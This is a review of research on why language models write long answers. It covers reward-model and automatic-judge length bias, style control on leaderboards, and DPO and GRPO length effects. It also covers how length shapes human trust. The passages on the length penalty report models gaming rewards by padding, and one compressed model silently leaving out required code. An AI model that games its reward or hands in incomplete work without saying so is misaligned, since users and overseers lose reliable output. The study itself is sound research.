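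That percentage doesn't apply to preference data in general, because Kim and colleagues selected pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. It may also be too high if some rewrites dropped content and the automatic check didn't catch it. Still, in about half of these pairs, the longer answer lost its advantage when it was reworded more concisely.

They then trained reward models on the reversed pairs, along with same-length pairs in which one answer had worse content. Compared with an ordinary reward model, the best of these cut the chat model's average answer length by 45%, from 2,048 to 1,118 on the AlpacaEval benchmark's length measure. With a correction for length, the chat model's win rate against a Llama 2 chat model rose from 19% to 37%. Even without the correction, it rose from 28% to 33%.

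The reward model behind this improvement was weak. On the first version of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, it chose the better answer 50.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. In pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%. The new training stopped the model from usually choosing the wrong answer in these pairs, but its choices were still about as accurate as guessing. All of these tests used a small chat model with 3 billion parameters, and a larger one might benefit less.

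Bu and colleagues wanted to keep the preference for length where it was justified. Like ODIN, their adaptive method splits the reward into a quality score and a length score, but it keeps the length score. A third component uses the prompt to set how much length counts, so that length can raise the reward more when the prompt asks for a full explanation than when it asks for a single fact. They compared their method with an ordinary reward model, with data balanced by length and with ODIN, using WebGPT and a 7-billion-parameter model.

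| Reward model | Accuracy | Average tokens after training | Win / tie / loss against ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 261 | – |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | 125 | 25% / 30% / 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 206 | 28% / 41% / 31% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 228 | 37% / 35% / 28% |

The adaptive method was the only one that both shortened answers and improved them overall. Balancing the data shortened answers by more than half, and GPT-4o, which judged the comparisons, often preferred the ordinary model's longer answers. The adaptive method's advantage over ODIN is less certain, because its answers were longer than ODIN's and automatic judges can favour length.

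The test also does not reliably separate the length a question needs from raters' bias toward longer answers. Bu and colleagues sorted their test pairs into questions that call for length and questions that don't by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. If a rater chose a padded answer only because it looked thorough, this procedure would count the question as calling for a long answer. The adaptive method may therefore have kept some of the bias it was meant to remove.

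Other groups' tests did not reproduce Chen and colleagues' good results with ODIN. Bu and colleagues' comparison showed a small loss, and Kim and colleagues found that their version of ODIN halved the length of answers but had a length-corrected win rate of 12%, compared with 19% for the ordinary reward. In Zhao and colleagues' test, ODIN hardly changed the balance between pairs in which the longer answer won and pairs in which the shorter one did. These groups used different models and data, and each was promoting a rival method. Schulman told Patel that researchers have an incentive to make the methods they compare against look worse. ODIN's benefit is therefore uncertain, but the tests together show that developers can shorten answers considerably without losing quality, and that a crude correction can remove useful detail along with the padding.

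### Newer reward models can penalise length

Most of this research used small models and reward models that clearly favoured longer answers. Developers have since built training sets meant to remove that bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time, and one from 2023 based on the DeBERTa model.

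They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. For each problem, they prepared a correct solution, a wrong solution and a padded version of the correct one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. A language model produced the padded versions by adding explanation and context to the correct solutions, which raised their average to 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

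| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The old model failed to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually scored the right one higher when padding made it much longer. All four newer models ranked the right solution above the wrong one more often when the right one was concise. Fein and colleagues didn't report how often the concise solution beat the verbose one directly, but a minimum follows from the table. The wrong solution was the same in both comparisons, so on at least 25% of the problems (81.2% minus 56.2%), AllenAI's model must have ranked the concise solution above the wrong one and the verbose solution below it. For the Skywork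 models, the minimum is between 7.5% and 14%. The table doesn't show which correct solution scored higher on the remaining problems.

Scoring a concise solution above a padded one with the same answer is reasonable and, for most users, desirable. But a reward model shouldn't score a wrong solution above a right one because the right one is long. AllenAI's model scored the wrong solution higher 44% of the time when the right one was padded, and 19% of the time when it was concise. A chat model trained with such a reward might leave out useful working, or give a short wrong answer instead of a longer correct one. Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection.

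Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, still tended to give higher rewards to longer answers on the more varied answers in RewardBench 2. The correlation between length and reward was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Longer answers in that benchmark may also be better on average, so a positive correlation doesn't prove bias. The evidence that newer models penalise length comes from answers to mathematics problems that a model padded on request, and it may not apply to essays or advice.

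Fein and colleagues partly corrected the error without retraining. They found a direction in the reward model's internal activity that separated verbose solutions from concise ones, and removed it. AllenAI's model then chose the verbose correct solution over the wrong one 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, while its result for concise solutions barely changed. The same change removed DeBERTa's preference for padding but left its accuracy close to chance for both verbose and concise solutions.

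The content of the extra words also affects reward models' scores. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer, the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of about 23 percentage points, even though the answer was longer. Training a chat model on these rewards would encourage it to add explanation but not doubt.

Reward models can favour paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as well as length, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for all of these. A list with bold headings is usually longer than a plain sentence, so rewarding formatting can lengthen answers even when length itself is no longer rewarded. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias tends to shift training towards exploiting others. For example, a chat model that can no longer raise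 its score by adding paragraphs might raise it by sounding more certain.

### Preferred answers in medicine

Better reward models don't change what raters choose. Expert raters might look past length, particularly when a mistake could hurt someone. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, August 2026) examined 26,804 choices by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. The clinicians compared answers from 13 language models to medical questions without knowing which model wrote each answer. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness.

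The preferred answers were systematically longer but often no safer. In about 5,200 comparisons with detailed ratings of both answers, the clinician's preferred answer was no more accurate than the other in 39% of cases and no less harmful in 46%. In about a fifth of comparisons, it was no better on any safety criterion.

Most of these cases were ties, however. The clinicians chose an answer they had rated as less accurate only 2.1% of the time, and one they had rated as more harmful only 4% of the time. When two answers seemed equally safe, they had to decide on some other basis, and length may have been part of it. A statistical model that used only length, clarity and completeness explained the choices slightly better than one that used only accuracy and harmlessness (0.59 against 0.55, where higher is better). Combining all the features gave 0.73, far less than the sum of the two scores,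 so the two groups of features overlap a great deal. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the first model also included clarity and completeness, which are real virtues in medical advice.

Longer answers also failed more often. Clinicians gave a negative rating for accuracy to 50% of the long answers and 24% of the short ones, and the figures for harmlessness were almost the same. Length may not have caused these failures, since harder cases may lead to longer answers. Failure rates were also higher when the question was long, and the models faced different mixes of cases, some of which required reading heart traces from images. A reward model trained only on the clinicians' choices could still learn to favour length from the many pairs in which neither answer was safer.

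## How automatic judges, training formulas and reasoning add length

Developers use language models as well as human raters to compare answers, and some of these automatic judges also favour longer ones. Some training formulas push a model towards longer answers whether or not any rater prefers them. A model trained on tasks with checkable answers can also earn more reward by reasoning at greater length.

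### Padded and truncated answers

An automatic judge reads a question and two answers, then names the better one or declares a tie. Developers use such judges because they are much cheaper than people. Some train models on the judges' choices, and many compare versions of a model by how often each one wins. If the judge favours length, both practices favour wordier models.

Because longer answers are sometimes better, Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used two sets of answers to separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. For the first set, a model wrote 50 answers averaging 64 words, and expanded versions averaging 178 words that were meant to add elaboration but no new facts. A judge that assessed only content would call these pairs ties or choose the shorter answer. For the second set, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, to about 40% of their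 length, so the longer answer in each pair was more complete.

The score for the padded pairs is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. If there were no ties, a score of +0.44 would mean that the judge chose the longer answer in 72% of pairs and the shorter one in 28%.

| Judge | Padded pairs, simple prompt | Padded pairs, step-by-step prompt | Truncated pairs: chose the complete answer |
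|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

All five judges could usually tell when more than half of an answer was missing. A judge that just favoured longer answers would also pass that test, so the padded pairs are a better check for length bias. On those, the Llama judge and both Gemini judges clearly favoured the longer answer, perhaps because elaboration looks like thoroughness. Asking the judges to analyse the answers step by step increased the preference for longer answers in four judges and left it unchanged in the fifth, possibly because a longer answer gives the judge more good points to list.

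The Claude judge lacked the strong preference of the other three, but the evidence that it preferred shorter answers is weak. If there were no ties, −0.12 would mean 28 choices against 22, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. The padded pairs are also flawed, because in 16 of the 50 the "expansion" was shorter than the original. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

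Formatting swayed most of the judges even more than length did. Given the same content in plain prose and with headings, lists and bold text, every judge except GPT-4o strongly preferred the formatted version, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, also found that automatic judges put style above factuality and safety. Even a few such judgments may affect a model. In *From Lists to Emojis*, a study of how formatting affects preference training, less than 1% of biased data was enough to introduce a significant bias.

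### Correcting a win rate for length

AlpacaEval, a popular test of chat models, shows how much a judge's preference for long answers can distort a score. For each of the test's 805 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo acts as the judge and compares a model's answer with a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) changed models' win rates just by adding an instruction about length. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers is 50% by definition. It rose to 64.3% when they told the model to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise while keeping all the necessary information. Asking for detail also raised the win rate of Claude 2.1, an older model, from 15.7% to 24.4%.

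Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fit a regression to the judge's choices:

P(model's answer wins) = logistic(model term + length term + prompt term)

Here logistic(s) means 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The model term measures how good the model is compared with the baseline, and the prompt term accounts for some prompts being harder than others. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers and levels off when the difference is large, so a thousand extra words count for little more than a few hundred. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all prompts.

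Suppose for one prompt the model term is −0.2, the length term is 0.6 and the prompt term is 0. The judge prefers the model's answer with probability logistic(0.4), or 60%. Without the length term the probability is logistic(−0.2), or 45%, so the judge would have preferred the baseline's answer more often than not if the model's had been as short.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores under the three instructions ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places, which fits the suspicion that some developers had exploited the judge's bias toward long answers. The corrected ranking also agreed better with a ranking based on human votes, with a correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94, although the improvement fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical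 significance.

Developers could also try to game the correction. If a model cut its answers short whenever it was doing badly, the regression might attribute the losses to shortness and raise the model's score. Dubois and colleagues therefore limit how much the length term can explain.

Researchers have since used the length-controlled win rate to compare training methods. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used it, among other measures, to test corrected reward models, and Kim and colleagues used it in their 2026 study of length bias.

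### Style control on the public leaderboard

The human votes in that comparison came from Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. Visitors send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and a Bradley-Terry regression turns the votes into a ranking. Length has to be separated from quality in these votes too, just as it does with automatic judges.

In August 2024, the leaderboard's team introduced a correction called style control. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, it adds the style of the two answers to the regression:

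P(A wins) = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + c × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B) + similar terms for headings, bold text and lists)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length makes it relative. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20 / 1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 20 / 60, or 0.33. The regression estimates c and each model's strength together from the votes. The published ranking uses only the strengths.

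Length had by far the largest effect of the four style features. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Li and colleagues warn that the correction may discount some real quality. An answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better, and the regression can't isolate how much of its success was due to length alone.

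Arena now publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking began showing uncorrected scores by default in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. In May 2026, Arena used the same kind of regression to remove two other biases, one of which favoured the answer on the left. Scale AI's rival leaderboard, described in the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting.

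These corrections reduce the ranking advantage a developer gets from a wordy model, but they don't change the model or the ratings and formulas used to train it.

### Direct preference optimization

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model on preference data directly, by making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The chat model then contains an implicit reward for every answer y to a prompt x:

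r(x, y) = β × (log P(y | x) − log P₀(y | x))

P is the probability that the model now gives the answer, P₀ is the probability that it gave before this training, and β is a constant. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and the reward is therefore also a sum, with one term for each token:

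r(x, y) = β × Σ (log P(token) − log P₀(token))

The reward is a sum over tokens, so a longer answer can have a higher reward. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made every token in two answers 10% more probable. Each token then adds 0.1 × log(1.1), or about 0.0095, to the reward, so a 100-token answer has a reward of 0.95 and a 300-token answer has a reward of 2.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater would prefer the longer answer with a probability of 87%, even though the tokens in both answers gained equally.

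Summing over tokens can also give the longer answer a lower reward, if training has made every token less probable. But in most preference data, the chosen answer is more often the longer one, and in those pairs a slight rise in the probability of each token is enough to give the chosen answer the higher reward. DPO can therefore turn a modest preference for longer answers in the data into a stronger one in the model.

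One remedy is to divide the sum by the number of tokens, and another is to correct the preference data. Huang and colleagues estimated the average reward that a reward model gave to answers of each length and subtracted it from the scores. They then used the corrected scores to decide which answers DPO should treat as better. The length-controlled win rate improved in all four combinations of chat model and reward model that they tried.

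### Dividing the penalty by length

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for training models on checkable tasks. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Right answers get a positive number and wrong answers a negative one. Training then makes the tokens of right answers more probable and those of wrong answers less probable.

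*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in the training formula GRPO, which divides each answer's effect by the number of tokens in that answer. If two wrong answers each get a penalty of 1, the penalty per token is 0.01 for an answer of 100 tokens but only 0.001 for an answer of 1,000. This penalty also applies to the token that ends the answer, so training discourages the model from stopping after 100 tokens ten times as strongly as from stopping after 1,000. The model therefore learns to ramble when it can't find the right answer.

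The same division favours short right answers, because each of their tokens gets a larger boost. Experiments are needed to show which effect is stronger. *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a critique of how developers apply reinforcement learning to language models, compared two simpler training methods, one using only right answers and the other using both right and wrong ones. The model that also trained on wrong answers wrote longer outputs, which is consistent with the argument.

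Liu and colleagues corrected this by dividing by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by the answer's own length. They also dropped the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. They called the new version Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right", and trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with each version.

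Reward and length rose together at first in both cases. When the reward began to level off, the GRPO-trained model's answers kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO kept length under control. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially shorter without hurting performance. Part of the steady growth of answers during this kind of training seems to have come from the division, though some researchers had taken the growth as a sign that models were learning to reflect on their work.

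The error is older than GRPO. The published formula for its predecessor, PPO (proximal policy optimization), doesn't divide by length, but all five of the popular open-source programs that Liu and colleagues examined did. They suspect that programmers carried the step over from pretraining, where every stretch of text has the same length and the division makes no difference. If so, this source of length was unintended. *What Broke & Why* lists the correction among the standard repairs to GRPO. Large companies haven't disclosed whether their private training code ever had the same flaw.

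### When longer reasoning earns more reward

Answers also grew under the corrected formula while the reward was rising, probably because longer working helps a model solve more problems. A model does a limited amount of computing for each token. If it writes down intermediate results, it can use them in later steps, and it has more chances to notice a mistake and start again. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of R1, from a model called DeepSeek-V3-Base, which already stopped to correct itself before any reinforcement learning. Partway through a problem about Pascal's triangle, the base model wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Reinforcement learning makes such habits more common when they lead to right answers.

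Training can make reasoning longer than is worth paying for. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of problems with 500 tokens of working, 75% with 1,000 tokens and 76% with 2,000. The reward counts only right answers, so the first increase in length adds 0.15 to the average reward and the second adds 0.01. Training favours even the second increase because it raises the reward, although it is poor value for anyone who pays for the tokens.

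Real models sometimes keep reasoning past the point where it helps. That point depends on the model and the problem. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero reconsidered its work more often than its base model did, but that answers containing such reflection weren't necessarily more accurate.

Longer reasoning lengthens the visible answer only if the answer includes the reasoning. In one prompt format that Liu and colleagues used, the model is told to reason step by step and put its final result in a box, so the reader sees everything. In another, it is told to reason between two markers and then write its answer, so a chat app can hide the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning may explain why, in Borisov and colleagues' tests, switching reasoning on usually made little difference to the length of the visible answer.

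### What a length penalty did to Qwen3-4B

Developers can discourage overlong reasoning by rewarding longer answers less, but a careless penalty can reward wrong answers for being short. *EFRame* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, describes this problem when the reward is a score for correctness plus a score for brevity. If every answer in a group is wrong, the correctness scores are all the same and cancel out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The answers then differ only in their brevity scores, so the model learns to give shorter wrong answers.

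Researchers who trained Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, on 2,400 mathematics problems avoided this by multiplying the two parts:

reward = correct × (1 − α × logistic(z))

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, α sets the strength of the penalty, and z is how many standard deviations longer an answer is than the average correct answer in its group. With α at 0.4, a correct answer of average length gets 0.80, one a standard deviation longer gets 0.71, and one a standard deviation shorter gets 0.89. A wrong answer gets 0 at any length, so a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one.

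The most compressed version of the model wrote about 15% as many tokens as the original. At α = 0.4, accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, held steady, although the model attempted each problem only once. Much of the original model's reasoning therefore seems to have been unnecessary for mathematics.

On other tasks, the model began to take shortcuts. The researchers gave it a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelt word and asked how many spelling mistakes it contained. The original model usually went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. With the penalty, accuracy fell to 84%, and in half of the failures the model had checked whole paragraphs at once. Prompting it to think step by step made it check word by word again.

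In a programming task, the user asked the model to move one function out of a block of code and return the whole block. The most compressed version often moved the function correctly but stopped before copying out the rest of the code, so its answer was incomplete. Its reasoning contained no sign that it would leave anything out. When the researchers rearranged the code so that a later part also needed editing, the model did include that part.

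A stronger penalty had the welcome side effect that the model wrote more often in its reasoning that it had relied on a hint. The researchers tested this with multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and looked at the cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer. The original model also disclosed its reliance on the hint more often when its reasoning was shorter, but this explained only about 40% of the increase at the strongest penalty, and the researchers couldn't explain the rest. An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, had reported the opposite, but it counted any mention of the hint, even when the model wrote that it would ignore the hint.

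On 2,500 requests for help with fraud and deception, the model trained with the penalty also refused curtly more often and explained why less often. On 100 ordinary requests from real users, an automatic judge found little difference in accuracy, tone or amount of information between models trained with and without the penalty. The experiments used only small models, and larger ones may respond differently to the penalty.

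## Why longer answers are trusted more, and whether they are more accurate

People usually ask a chat model about something they don't already know, get one answer, and have to decide whether to believe it. In experiments, people are more likely to believe an answer that comes with a longer explanation, even if the explanation has no effect on whether the answer is right. Whether longer answers are more accurate depends on why they are long. Models tend to write more when they are uncertain, and those answers are wrong more often, but telling a model to be brief can also make it less accurate.

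### Trust, reliance, satisfaction and accuracy

Suppose a user asks whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, and the model answers "Yes" and adds a paragraph of supporting detail. The correct answer is no, because Brazil has only about half. A researcher could measure four things here:

- perceived trustworthiness, or how likely the user thinks the "yes" is to be correct
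- reliance, or whether the user acts on it, for example by giving "yes" as their own answer in a quiz
- satisfaction, or whether the user finds the answer clear, useful and complete
- accuracy, or whether the "yes" is correct

A user can be satisfied with an answer but still check it before relying on it, or doubt an answer but use it because they have nothing better.

The answer people trust more is often not the more accurate one. *Trust Me on This* (2026) is a user study of answers that draw on retrieved documents. Participants saw two responses to the same query, one objectively better than the other, and chose the one they found more trustworthy. Many chose the worse response when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable. Satisfaction doesn't always rise with length, though. Borisov and colleagues cite research by Juneja and colleagues in which people preferred short answers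 for simple tasks.

### Length as a cue

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo studied the effect of message length in a 1984 experiment. They gave students either three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam. The arguments were either all strong or all weak, and the exam would affect only some of the students. The number of arguments had more influence on students the exam wouldn't affect, while the quality of the arguments had more influence on those it would. Students with little reason to think hard seem to have treated the number of arguments as a sign that the case was good.

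Even chat users who care a great deal about an answer may take the same shortcut if they lack the knowledge to judge it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, review research in which people preferred longer and more detailed explanations. They also suggest that people who don't engage closely with an explanation rely on its fluency or on superficial signs of expertise.

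It is reasonable to treat detail as some evidence of knowledge when a person wrote the answer, because someone who knows nothing about South America would struggle to write a convincing paragraph about its population. A language model can produce an equally convincing paragraph whether or not its answer is right, so detail is much weaker evidence.

### The same answers at three lengths

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of length directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Of the 301 people they recruited in the United States, 122 saw the models' ordinary explanations and 179 saw explanations that varied in length and stated confidence. Each person read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

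GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the answers were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

Each model chose its answer first and then received a second prompt asking it to explain that answer. For the 179 people in the second experiment, the researchers produced nine kinds of explanation by combining three lengths with three levels of confidence: "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". The shortest explanations gave only the answer and the level of confidence. The table shows the median word counts.

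| Model | Long | Short | Answer and confidence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM 2 | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 24 | 9 |

The model's answer was fixed before it wrote the explanation, so a longer explanation couldn't make the answer more accurate. Participants were still most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none.

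Steyvers and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations differed in their effect as if they didn't. The Bayes factor for a difference between short explanations and none was over 100. These factors don't measure how large the differences are.

Longer explanations didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a participant was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare answers. The data were about four times as likely if there was no real difference as if there was one.

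The models' internal probabilities distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones much better than participants did. For the ordinary explanations in the first experiment, participants' AUC was about 0.6, while the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers gave an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations evidently didn't convey much of the information in those probabilities.

Stated confidence strongly affected participants at every length. To test whether this effect could be useful, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. In these cases, participants' confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

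However, better-placed trust didn't make participants' own answers more accurate. A reader can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing which answer is right. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

The experiment has two main weaknesses. The models are old, and people may respond differently to the style of newer ones. The explanations also differed in content as well as length. For example, the correct answer to one question was that two carts have the same velocity immediately after they collide and stick together. The short, confident explanation included the false claim that velocity "is conserved in collisions", when it is momentum that is conserved. The long, confident explanation correctly included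 the fact that carts stuck together share a final velocity. A reader who knew some physics would have had good reason to prefer the long one.

A short explanation adds a reason that a bare answer lacks, so comparing the two reveals little about the effect of length alone. Comparing short and long explanations comes closer to testing length, because both give reasons. Even then, some of the extra confidence may have come from better reasons rather than more words.

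### What explanations and sources change

Kim and colleagues varied whether an answer came with an explanation, not how long the explanation was. The effect of an explanation is hard to separate from the effect of length, because adding one turned a one-sentence answer into a paragraph of up to 180 words.

They asked 308 people factual questions with two possible answers, including the one about Brazil. They chose 12 questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Participants saw responses from an invented model called Theta, gave their own answers and rated the responses. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers also varied whether a response included three links to sources.

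The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last column averages the results for Theta's right and wrong answers.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

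Explanations raised agreement with Theta from about 70% to 79% when it was right and from about 73% to 80% when it was wrong, averaged over responses with and without sources. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Participants clicked on sources only about 28% of the time, but 45 people wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with its sources.

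People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because of the choice of questions. Most people's intuition was wrong on these questions, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. People would presumably catch more mistakes on easier questions.

Explanations had an even larger effect on satisfaction. When Theta's answers came without sources, participants rated the justification for wrong answers at 2.8 out of 7 without an explanation and 5.5 with one. The ratings for right answers were almost identical, at 2.6 and 5.5. An explanation also cut the share of participants likely to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65% to 28%. A satisfying explanation may therefore discourage the questions that would expose a mistake.

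Extra text can also help a reader find an error. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was contradictory than when it was consistent or absent. This result comes from only three questions, but it suggests that detail is useful when readers can check it against the conclusion.

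Text may raise readers' confidence even when it adds nothing. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using language models in place of human readers.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Reasoning models can show the user a long record of their working, usually called a reasoning trace. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether seeing this trace helps people judge the answer. They gave 125 high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had studied the subjects but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves.

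Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment of whether an answer was right. Participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer.

| Participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
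|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. Full traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, but each group had only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The seven-point fall with arguments for and against could also be due to chance.

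The study also didn't vary length by itself. People accepted somewhat fewer answers with summaries than with full traces, but the summaries also left out false starts and changed the wording, as well as being shorter.

In the same study, participants judged answers less accurately when they found the full reasoning trace helpful. When they found it helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged correctly 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged correctly 67% of the time. They rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because it had already convinced them.

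### Medium-length answers and planted errors

Readers might catch the most mistakes in answers of moderate length, which contain enough reasoning to check but not so much that an error is hard to spot. Friedman, Wang and colleagues found some evidence for this in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026). They asked 24 professionals to evaluate GPT-5's answers to 15 questions from a standard test of critical thinking. One question was whether a statement about free speech depends on a particular assumption.

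The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words. Eight were correct. In the other seven, the researchers changed the conclusion but not the reasoning, so a careful reader could notice that the two didn't match. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant judged an answer correctly, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer was wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
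| Answer was right | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

Participants did best with medium-length wrong answers, but the evidence is thin. The intervals overlap, and the researchers sorted the answers into three groups by length afterwards instead of writing each answer at three lengths. Only seven answers were wrong, so a typical group had two or three of them, and one unusually easy error could have produced much of the difference. Friedman and colleagues call for a new study with answers of 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information.

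The answers in the study were also shorter than those that people commonly complain are too long. The longest was half the length of DeepSeek's reply about penicillin.

### Models write more when they are unsure

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, found that longer answers were less accurate on questions whose correct answers had at most three words. They told 14 models to answer as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could, and counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose.

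All of the models gave some verbose responses despite the instruction. Llama 3-70B did so about 14% of the time and GPT-4o about 29%. Zhang and colleagues call this verbosity compensation, by analogy with people who talk around a question when they don't know the answer. Their examples include:

- vagueness, such as "It is very large" when the question asked for the size of a dataset and the answer was 3,029
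- repeating the question, such as "Pistacia has more species" when the question asked which of two plant genera had more
- listing several possibilities, such as "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when the answer was "Bunny costumes"

Other responses added unrequested detail or formatting.

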